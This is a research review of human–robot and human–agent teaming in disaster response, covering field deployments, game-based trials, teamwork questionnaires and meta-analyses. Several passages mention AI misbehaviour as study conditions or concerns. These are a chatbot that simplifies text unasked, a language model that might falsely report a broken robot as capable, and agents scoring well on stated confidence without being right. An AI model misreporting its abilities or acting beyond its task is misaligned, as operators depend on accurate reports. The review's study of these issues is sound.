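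For *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) observed 20 of the 23 teams in their control rooms and compared the teams' methods with their results. Teams tended to do better if they balanced the abilities of the operator with those of the robot, and if they combined data from several sensors and let the operator see it from different viewpoints. These findings come from outside IHMC and agree with its approach, but they are correlations among teams whose robots differed greatly. KAIST's winning robot, for example, could move on wheels as well as legs, which helped on flat floors.

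*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) made the comparison that the contests lacked, testing the same kind of robot team on 16 real search missions, some with a human operator and some without. The missions followed the rules of a later DARPA contest, in which robots search tunnels and caves for objects and for mannequins that stand in for survivors. The robots found more and covered more ground with an operator. Results were similar under routine conditions, so the operator helped mainly in unusual situations, such as a passage where the robots were likely to get into difficulty. Even after successful missions, operators reported that they couldn't always understand what the robots were doing.

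After the 2015 finals, IHMC concluded that such robots were not yet ready for disasters. They couldn't balance well enough and were poor at recognising and reacting to problems. Atkeson and colleagues added that a rescue robot is useless if people have to rescue it.

### TRADR in Amatrice and at a training plant

Simpler tracked and flying robots were already working at disaster sites. TRADR, the European project in which Mioch and colleagues tested their work agreements, focused on missions lasting days. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes the project's aim as making experience persistent, so that a team keeps both its map of the area and what it has learned about working together.

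After an earthquake devastated the Italian town of Amatrice on 24 August 2016, the fire brigade asked TRADR to survey two medieval churches that were too dangerous for people to enter. Kruijff-Korbayová, Freda and colleagues report in *Deployment of Ground and Aerial Robots in Earthquake-Struck Amatrice in Italy* that ten researchers arrived within 48 hours with two ground robots and three drones. They worked for ten hours under a senior fire brigade commander, so it was clear who could give orders.

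At the first church, a drone inspected the doorway before the team decided to send in the ground robots, one of which stayed inside for four hours. At the second, the team judged from a drone's pictures that the entrance was too risky for the ground robots. The only other way in was a narrow hole in the roof, which the pilot of the smallest drone couldn't see, so two larger drones hovered outside and filmed the hole. An assistant watched their video and told the pilot how to steer, and the small drone got in and out safely on a 25-minute flight.

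The close coordination here was between the pilot and the assistant. The drones gave them a shared view of the hole but did not have to understand the plan. The mission was still a clear success. It produced three-dimensional models that engineers used to design supports for the churches, and no firefighter had to risk being under a collapsing roof.

de Greeff, Mioch and colleagues (2018), in *Persistent Robot-Assisted Disaster Response*, observe that rescuers in real disasters generally operate robots by remote control and use only their most robust functions, because nobody wants to experiment when lives are at risk. TRADR tried its more advanced functions in an exercise at a training plant in November 2017. Firefighters played out the aftermath of an industrial explosion, with victims to find and leaking or burning substances to deal with. They had four ground robots with different equipment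 and could use two at a time. The system also offered autonomous exploration, shared maps, speech recognition and working agreements.

Over ten outings, the teams found all the victims and hazards, but they left some functions unused or underused despite a full day of training. De Greeff and colleagues had expected sophisticated support to make the work easier, and conclude that people need more training than expected before they can use and trust such a system.

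This is a serious problem for teams formed on the spot. A function that lets a robot explore a building alone may save an operator a lot of effort, but only if the operator can predict where the robot will go and knows how to call it back. Without that knowledge, steering by hand is a sensible choice. The exercise had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the advanced functions helped when the firefighters did use them. Still, the participants were firefighters doing a realistic job, and they said they would want the robots on real missions.

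### ORCHID and the agent that made plans

In TRADR, people told machines where to go. The British ORCHID project, run by the universities of Southampton, Oxford and Nottingham, also tried having a software agent direct people.

The researchers tested it in AtomicOrchid, a game in which players with smartphones hurry around a real place to deal with a simulated disaster. The players have different roles, and a task may need a particular combination, such as a medic and a firefighter. A planning agent works out who should team up and which task they should take. Headquarters staff follow the game on a map.

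Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues (2016) compared games with the agent to games in which people did all the planning. When the people at headquarters could ask the agent for plans, the players completed more tasks and worked more efficiently. The commanders also spent less time on individual assignments and more on supervision. Ramchurn and colleagues warn that unlimited freedom to request plans could lead to poor performance. For instance, a commander might keep asking for a new plan, so that players turn back before they reach anyone.

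Two further field trials differed in where people could intervene. In one, the agent sent its instructions straight to the players, and headquarters stepped in only when necessary. The players discussed the instructions with the people around them, and whether they followed one depended partly on how the group was getting on. In the other trial, coordinators at headquarters reviewed the agent's plans first and corrected some of them. In most cases, the coordinator and the agent worked together successfully.

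A correction isn't necessarily an improvement. The coordinator may know something the agent doesn't, such as that two players are exhausted, or may break up a good pairing because the reason for it isn't obvious. Researchers could distinguish these cases by replaying the same situation in simulation with the original plan and with the corrected one. They would also need to know why the coordinator made the change, because an efficient plan can still overburden someone.

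Where plans are checked matters most when communications fail. If every plan has to pass through headquarters, a broken link stops planning for everyone. Players who receive instructions directly can at least finish their current task, and two players standing next to each other can agree on a change that nobody at headquarters would have thought of.

*A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues) describes ORCHID's full system, which combines reports from the public, helps people direct several drones and plans tasks for responders on the ground. It also records the provenance of information, meaning where each item came from and what the system did with it. If a report of a blocked road turns out to be false, rescuers can find the plans that relied on it. Different agencies could also use this record to check each other's information. Experts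 and volunteers took part in the design workshops and trials, and the researchers tested each part of the system against a conventional alternative. However, because a player who ignores an instruction in a game risks only points, the trials are better evidence of how people negotiate with an agent than of how often rescuers would obey one.

### ASIST and the agent that advised the team

The agents in DARPA's ASIST programme (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams) had a smaller role. They watched a human team carry out a rescue, tried to infer what each member knew and intended, and sent advice, but had no rescue tasks of their own.

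In one of its main studies, teams of three searched a damaged building in a version of the computer game Minecraft. A medic treated victims, an engineer cleared rubble and a transporter carried victims to safety. They depended on each other, because the medic couldn't treat someone behind a pile of rubble until the engineer had removed it. If the engineer was working at the other end of the building and didn't know the medic was waiting, a good adviser would tell the engineer.

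To do this, an adviser needs a model of what each person believes, like the one Wray and colleagues proposed, and a way to judge when to interrupt.

A team's opinion of an adviser may be a poor measure of how good the adviser is. In *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025), Rhyse Bendell and colleagues grouped teams by how well suited their members seemed to the task and to working with others. Teams that performed better had a higher opinion of their own teamwork, but their opinion of the adviser didn't depend significantly on their performance. People with more aptitude for the task or for teamwork tended to rate the adviser more favourably.

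A team's approval is therefore poor evidence that the advice raised its score. Bendell and colleagues' analysis can't settle that question either, because it compared different kinds of teams that all had advisers. Settling it requires a comparison with similar teams that receive no advice, and preferably also with teams that receive the same number of messages at random times. The second comparison would show whether a higher score came from the agent's understanding of the team or simply from reminders to talk to each other.

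### Who decides about the victims

An agent that only advises can leave every decision to people, but a robot inside a burning building may have to make some itself. Researchers at Delft and TNO have studied how to divide such decisions between people and machines while preserving meaningful human control, especially when the decisions are moral.

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), Jasper van der Waa and colleagues compared three ways of dividing work between health care professionals and an agent. They worked on simulated triage, with too few resources to treat every patient as the guidelines required. The designs ranged from an agent that advised the professional, who made the decisions, to an agent that made the decisions under the professional's supervision.

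The professionals found the simulation believable. They felt in control of the team's moral conduct when they could quickly see the consequences of a decision, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences appeared much later. They seldom used the agent's explanations during the task, perhaps because of time pressure or too much trust in the agent, although they said afterwards that the explanations were useful. An agent can thus provide observability at a time when people are unable to use it.

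In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (2024), Ruben Verhagen, Mark Neerincx and Myrthe Tielman considered dividing decisions between a robot and a person by type. The robot recognises which decisions are morally sensitive, passes these to the person and makes the others itself. The researchers asked a focus group of five experts how to measure whether the person really has control. The experts favoured measuring how well the person understands the situation and performs. They also stressed that a good outcome isn't enough without knowing the reasons behind it. The focus group's advice can improve the evaluation method, but it can't show that the division works in a fire.

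This approach is weakest where the robot has to recognise which decisions are moral. If it fails to recognise one, it will make the decision without asking, and the firefighter will take its silence to mean that nothing important has come up. This is another case of the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown, with a person's safety at stake.

#### A routine that saved more victims and hurt more of them

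In *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory*, Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx (2026) wanted to help a robot and a person who have never met work as a team. In their simulation, the two have to free a victim buried under rocks. The robot can lift large rocks, while the person is weaker but better at predicting which rocks will fall.

Earlier participants had recorded 209 routines they had developed with the robot. The researchers used software to group similar routines, chose a successful group and gave the robot a typical routine from it. The routine was to pick up a large rock from the top of the pile and drop it to one side. Twenty students then each played eight rounds with this robot. The researchers compared them with participants in an earlier study, whose robot had started with no routine.

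| | Victims rescued without the routine | Victims rescued with it | Harm to victim without the routine | Harm to victim with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0% | 55% | 733 | 160 |
| Round 4 | 47.6% | 75% | 286 | 160 |
| Round 8 | 25% | 10% | 535 | 1,190 |
| All eight rounds | 25.7% | 41.3% | 422 | 513 |

The routine saved an average of 283 seconds per round and helped most in the first round, when the partners had no experience with each other. But it did harm in the last rounds, which introduced a brown rock that could make the rescue impossible if someone put it in the wrong place. The routine did not cover brown rocks, and the robot's habit of moving heavy debris probably caused more rocks to fall on the victim.

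The improvement may also have little to do with teamwork. The chosen routine contains two actions by the robot and none by the person, so it may have made the robot better at its own job from the start. Kim and colleagues note that they didn't try a random routine or one chosen by an expert. Comparing results with an earlier group is also less reliable than randomly assigning people to the two robots.

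In this simulation, lifting a rock improved the chance of rescue but increased the risk of injury. A robot that sorts decisions would probably keep this one for itself, because it looks technical. The researchers had accepted the trade-off before the first student began, when they chose the group of routines mainly for its success rate, despite its slightly above-average figure for harm. They had a good reason, since a victim left trapped is worse off than one with an injury. But a firefighter working with the robot would need to know that somebody had made this choice. The routine is at least stored in readable form, so a fire service could inspect it and forbid its use near unstable rubble.

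### Language-model agents

Language-model agents already take part in emergency work, mostly in peripheral tasks. The American company Aurelian sells a voice agent that answers non-emergency calls for 911 centres, such as those about noise or parking. More than a dozen centres were using it by August 2025. If a caller has a real emergency, the agent is supposed to transfer the call to a human dispatcher at once. It faces the same sorting problem as the firefighting robot, and callers may not know how serious their situation is. The centres use the agent with real callers and dispatchers, but not in a controlled test. The most important measure is how many emergencies the agent fails to recognise, which can't be determined from the number of calls it has handled.

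Other researchers use language models to imitate the rescuers. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) presents VirT-Lab, a system in which a user describes a team, a place and a mission in ordinary words. Language-model agents then play the team members, who move around a two-dimensional map, talk and remember past events. The researchers compared a simulated rescue mission with results from real teams. They also had 12 people, some with professional experience of simulations, try the system and judge its realism, but no rescuers worked alongside the agents.

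A fire service could use such a system to test many ways of organising a search before holding a day-long exercise. But the simulated rescuers may misunderstand each other less often than real ones, or in different ways. In their basket game, Zeng and colleagues found large differences between how people and a language model settled on descriptions. A plan that works for simulated teams could therefore fail when a tired volunteer uses the word "searched" in a way that no agent did. Almutairi and colleagues had data from real teams for one rescue scenario, so a new kind of disaster would need its own comparison with real teams.

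Language models might help most with the problem found in TRADR, where a day's training wasn't enough. A firefighter who can't remember which menu starts the autonomous search could ask the system to start it, and could ask which of the four robots can close a leaking barrel. To test this, researchers could repeat the exercise at the training plant with two groups of firefighters, one using the original controls and the other also able to talk to the system. They should include a robot with a broken arm, to see whether the language model reports the fault or wrongly says the robot can close the barrel.

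## How the requirements are measured

Researchers who let firefighters talk to their robots could measure the effect on the team's results by counting rescued victims and closed barrels. They could also use a questionnaire to measure how well coordinated the firefighters feel. Neither method shows whether the firefighters know what a robot will do next, so measuring interpredictability requires testing their predictions.

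One test pauses a simulation at unannounced moments. The screens go blank, the participant answers questions about the situation, and the researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record. Mica Endsley developed the method in the late 1980s to measure pilots' situation awareness. To measure interpredictability, researchers can ask what the partner will do next, then restart the simulation and check the prediction. However, the pauses interrupt the work, and people who expect questions about their partner may watch it more closely than usual.

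Common ground and directability need other tests. To test common ground, researchers can ask each partner separately which roads are closed and what the other would answer. To test directability, they can give a participant a reason to change the agent's task, then record whether the agent switches tasks and how long this takes.

A team's result is usually easier to record, but it also depends on the machine's skill and the task's difficulty, and it may not match how people experience working together. In a search-and-rescue experiment by Zhao and colleagues, described in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, an agent adapted its instructions to the user. This did not improve performance overall, but people were less confused and frustrated when the complexity of the instructions matched their knowledge.

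### A questionnaire built on the three requirements

Attig and colleagues measure the feeling of cooperation with two questionnaires. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale (PCS) concerns a partner's behaviour during one piece of work. It is based on eight traits of a good agent that Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson had listed. They include observability, directability and reliability, which means being predictable and dependable. The other five are:

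- monitorability: others can judge its progress, and it signals possible trouble;
- communicativeness: it is informative, polite and aware of the context;
- self-assessment: it knows its limits and balances initiative with guidance;
- selectivity: it concentrates on what matters most;
- coordination: it manages dependencies and maintains common ground.

The researchers turned these descriptions into 15 statements in everyday language, each beginning "I had the feeling that". For example, the two statements for observability are that the agent could communicate its status and that it made clear what it wanted to achieve. People rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

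The Teaming Perception Scale (TPS) measures the sense of being a team, which may grow over repeated work. Three of its nine statements are about the team, such as "The agent and I were a team", three are about the person's own contribution, and three are about the partner's. The TPS draws on evolutionary theories in which cooperating means helping someone else to one's own disadvantage. Both scales have a version for human partners with nearly identical wording.

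Attig and colleagues tried the scales in three studies with 409 people in total:

- Ninety-four students played Hanabi, two games each with another person, a rule-based agent derived from human play, and an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one.
- A group of 182 people recruited online checked facts in encyclopedia articles with four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini. One version only corrected errors, one also supplied sources, one simplified the text although nobody had asked it to, and one failed to correct the facts.
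- A group of 133 electric-car drivers rated Tesla's trip planner. They completed only the PCS, because the planner has too little agency for a sense of teamwork to be likely.

#### Reliability

Attig and colleagues measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. If there are k statements and their average correlation is r, its standardised form is

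α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Cronbach's alpha for the PCS averaged 0.93, which is classed as excellent. With the 14 statements in the final version, an average correlation of about 0.49 between statements is enough to produce this value. A high alpha shows that the answers are consistent with one another, but not that they are correct. A questionnaire on which everyone recorded how much they liked the agent could score just as well.

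On the TPS, statements about the team averaged 0.91, those about the partner 0.77, and those about the person's own contribution only 0.55.

The 15 original PCS statements included one about whether the partner could recognise when the two had different approaches to the goal. The researchers dropped it because it fitted poorly with the rest and people were unsure how to answer it. Their uncertainty is understandable, because a person who hasn't noticed a difference can't judge whether the agent has. The omission is unfortunate for anyone studying common ground, since partners have to notice such differences before they can repair them.

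#### How people rated the three partners

The table gives average ratings from the Hanabi study. Its first four rows show ratings for single PCS statements that roughly correspond to observability and the three requirements.

| What people rated | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made its aims clear (observability) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Knew enough of my goals (common ground) | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
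| Was predictable (interpredictability) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Could be influenced by me (directability) | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Whole PCS | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| TPS: the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| TPS: my own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| TPS: the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

The learned agent scored far below the other two partners on both scales. The human partner scored slightly higher than the rule-based agent on the PCS, but the difference between them on the TPS as a whole was not statistically significant. Just before filling in the questionnaires, participants found out what kind of partner they had played with, so knowing that a partner was human may partly explain even that small lead.

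People found the rule-based agent as predictable as another person. They weren't asked to predict any moves, so we don't know whether they could predict the agent's moves as well as a person's.

Players' ratings of their own contribution hardly changed, however poor their partner was. Attig and colleagues suspect that people tend to think well of themselves as cooperators, but also point out that players cannot stop cooperating in Hanabi. These ratings were more consistent in the chatbot study, where people could choose how much effort to make.

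#### What the scale measures

PCS scores rose with every related measure. The average correlation was 0.74 with the partner's perceived competence, 0.68 with how transparent and predictable its handling of information seemed, 0.66 with trustworthiness and 0.53 with usefulness. Attig and colleagues had expected usefulness to have one of the weaker correlations. It had the weakest, though 0.53 is still strong. They caution that people answered all the questionnaires in one sitting, which can inflate correlations. For example, a participant annoyed by a bad chatbot may rate it low on every measure.

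The PCS also behaves statistically like a measure of one thing, so it doesn't separate the three requirements. Attig and colleagues suggest that designers look at single statements to find an agent's weak points. This is reasonable as a first hint, but one statement is less reliable than fourteen. The statements also cover mainly one direction. Someone can report that the agent was predictable, but not whether the agent predicted them.

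The scale is good at detecting when people find one partner much more cooperative than another. Attig and colleagues did not compare its scores with the teams' results, and recommend that later studies do so, using measures such as errors and how often people override the agent.

### A team that feels better coordinated than it is

In this invented example, the base commander works with her drones in a simulator for a morning. Researchers freeze the simulation 20 times and ask her what drone 2 will do in the next minute: keep patrolling, circle a vehicle, return to charge or call her.

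At 12 of the pauses nothing has changed, the drone carries on, and she is right every time. The other eight come just after an event such as a van stopping or the battery running low. In these cases the drone always does something other than carry on, and she is right only once. Her total is 13 out of 20, or 65%, which sounds respectable. But someone who always answered "carry on patrolling" would get 12 out of 20, or 60%. The share of the possible improvement over that simple rule that she achieves is

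(0.65 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 12.5%.

The software is no better at predicting her actions. At the same eight moments, it predicts whether she will open the drone's picture, send a second drone or do nothing. It is right twice, while random guessing would be right between two and three times on average.

At the end of the morning, she rates the drones 5 out of 6 for both predictability and being a team. The result is also excellent, since the swarm reported every van that stopped near the gate. Whenever drone 2 left its sector unexpectedly, a spare drone covered the sector, so she never had a coordination surprise. Her many correct predictions during the quiet periods also gave her good reason to feel that she understood the swarm.

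The next day two drones are out of service. She sends a patrol down the east road because she expects drone 2 to stay above it, but the drone returns to charge and no other drone replaces it. Of the three measures, only the predictions had shown any sign of this problem, and only once the researchers looked separately at the moments when something had changed.

CollabSim, the test environment from June 2026, produced a similar result with language-model agents. In one task, agents make different shapes and have to trade them to fill their orders. After every action, Chen and colleagues asked each agent about the state of the task, its partners' intentions and its own reasoning, and used the answers to calculate a score for shared understanding. In the standard version of the task, agents running on Llama-4 accepted no trades but scored about 0.9. Agents running on Claude 4.6 Sonnet accepted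 the largest share of the trades they were offered and had the lowest scores, about 0.8. The score was based on the agents' stated confidence and the similarity of their answers, so agents could score well without being right about one another.

### What the reviews found

Experiments on human-agent teams have mostly measured performance. Of the 76 studies in a 2022 review led by O'Neill, 70 measured performance, 39 workload, 24 trust and 23 situation awareness. Only 15 measured coordination, and only 6 measured shared mental models. Most studies took their measurements only once, although all of these can change as a team works.

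The review found that teams with an agent tended to do worse than all-human teams, and that agents with more autonomy tended to produce better outcomes. Training people and agents together consistently helped, and the quality of communication mattered more reliably than its quantity. The agents studied predate current language models, and O'Neill criticized them for mostly following fixed rules or responding to requests instead of anticipating their teammates' needs.

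The balance has shifted somewhat since then. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* covers 104 studies published between 2015 and August 2025 and assigns each to one main topic. Performance is still the most common topic, with 24 studies, followed by trust with 15 and explanations and transparency with 13. Ten studies are about team processes, including coordination and shared understanding, and eight are about communication. The paper does not grade the quality of the studies, so these counts don't indicate how good the evidence is.

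#### Are two better than the better one?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary.

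On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

The average hides large differences. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one experiment illustrate this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
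|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. When choosing between given options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better than either alone when creating something, such as a text or picture (g = 0.19), but there were few such studies and the gain could be due to chance. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average.

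This is strong evidence about AI advice but much weaker evidence about teams. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The analysis also left out any job that one party couldn't do alone. That excludes many of the tasks for which people form teams, such as moving the heavy crate from the storeroom, which neither the robot nor the person could lift alone.

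The AI systems are also old. Models have become better than most people at many more tasks since 2023, so if the pattern holds, a person who checks a model's decisions will now more often make them worse. That is an extrapolation, and some newer evidence suggests otherwise. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a 2025 study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because people and models made different kinds of error, which tended to cancel out.

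The study combined diagnoses that people and models had made separately. They didn't have to predict or redirect each other, so the results are evidence for the value of different abilities but provide little evidence about the three requirements. A hospital could get this benefit from a good voting rule, but the base commander couldn't, because she and her drones have to act on each other's information while the situation is changing.

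### Weaknesses of the experiments

Researchers sometimes have a hidden person play the agent, as in the later drone-crew experiment. This method, called Wizard of Oz, lets them study abilities that no machine yet has. But even when following a script, the hidden person understands hints, notices confusion and knows what people usually want, so the team may have common ground that no real agent could have provided. Language models have made the method less necessary, since researchers can now test many of these abilities in a working system.

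The participants are another weakness. According to O'Neill, all the research in his review took place in laboratories, where ad hoc student teams did simulated tasks with limited consequences. Students are convenient for testing whether a display is readable, but they don't bring the conventions of a fire crew or a cockpit, which are a large part of what an agent has to fit in with. Attig and colleagues' study does better here, since its drivers rated a system they used on real journeys.

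Short sessions miss much of what the theory covers. Attig and colleagues' students played two games with each partner, which is enough time to form an impression but hardly enough to establish precedents. It is also too short for common ground to erode, for an update to break expectations, or for the commander to stop reading reports that have been right for a month. Researchers can study these changes only by returning to the same team over weeks.

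A task can also be too simple to need the requirement under study. An experiment on common ground, for example, needs a task that goes wrong without it. In VirT-Lab, the system that simulates rescue teams with language-model agents, Almutairi and colleagues switched off all communication in one version of a search. The agents still rescued all 35 victims, in an average of 718 steps compared with 731 when they could talk. They could search separate rooms and carry victims out alone, so they had little to talk about, and the result doesn't show that rescuers in general can do without communication.

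The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that researchers planning a new test environment consulted specialists, who wanted enough complexity, realism and interdependence for laboratory results to apply in the field. Some also recommended using an existing environment, but the researchers had found no agreed one, since each laboratory had built its own. This makes results hard to compare, because a difference between two studies may come from the agents, the tasks or the measures. Chen, Yoon and Wan (2025) still list standardised test environments among the field's needs.

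Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues (2023) write in *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams* that researchers have plenty of theories about human teams but lack equivalent ones for teams with agents. Without such a theory, it is hard to say which measures a study should include.

### Simulated participants

Some researchers propose replacing human participants with language models to avoid the cost of human studies. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) describes early versions of the idea, with names such as "silicon samples" and "synthetic AI participants", and mentions a company that sold user research conducted without users. The approach is attractive for teaming research because a laboratory could run a thousand simulated teams overnight, keep them together for a simulated year and expose them to disasters that no ethics board would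 allow with human participants.

The proposal depends on simulated people behaving like real ones, and checks so far have had mixed results. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared 30 people with a participant simulated by GPT-4o in tests of programs that learn a person's preferred writing style over repeated interactions. GPT-4o did not simulate people's behaviour accurately, and its writing and judgements showed signs of bias and a lack of depth. The study covered one older model and one task, and Gröner and Chiou draw a lesson about method from it, not a general conclusion about simulated participants.

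Almutairi and colleagues compared their simulated rescuers with human teams from the ASIST programme. In 20 simulated missions, the agents rated their teams lower than people had rated theirs on all six aspects of teamwork in the questionnaire. The gap was widest for leadership and coordination, the aspect that matters most here, and narrowest for trust. The result for trust is less meaningful because the researchers had set the agents' trust in advance, high in half of the missions and low in the other half.

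*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines how researchers validate such simulations, describes a more successful case. In a test of leadership, people led teams of AI agents. The researchers also assigned the same leaders repeatedly to random groups of people and estimated how much each leader improved a group's performance. The two measures correlated at 0.81, so the test with AI teams was a good guide to who would lead people well. Because the AI replaced only the followers, the result supports using simulated teammates to assess a real person, a more modest aim than simulating the person whose reactions are being studied.

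*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites an earlier finding that simulated participants can be too accurate. This is a particular drawback in studies of interpredictability, because wrong predictions can be informative. The commander's wrong guesses about drone 2 were the most informative part of her test, and an overly accurate model would not have made them.

When an AI model stands in for a human participant, its answers can change with the personal description it receives, the wording of the question, the order of the options and the format of the reply. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) therefore argues that the evidence required depends on the claim. Researchers who want to learn how AI agents behave can study them directly and treat differences from people as findings. To draw conclusions about people, researchers first have to show that the agents' behaviour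 corresponds to that of people.

*UnexpectedParrots* uses simulation more safely, to try out a study before people take part. It examines the models' reasoning to see whether simulated people from different groups interpret a question in the same way. Attig and colleagues could have tested the statement about different approaches to the goal this way, and perhaps found that it was confusing before 94 students answered it.
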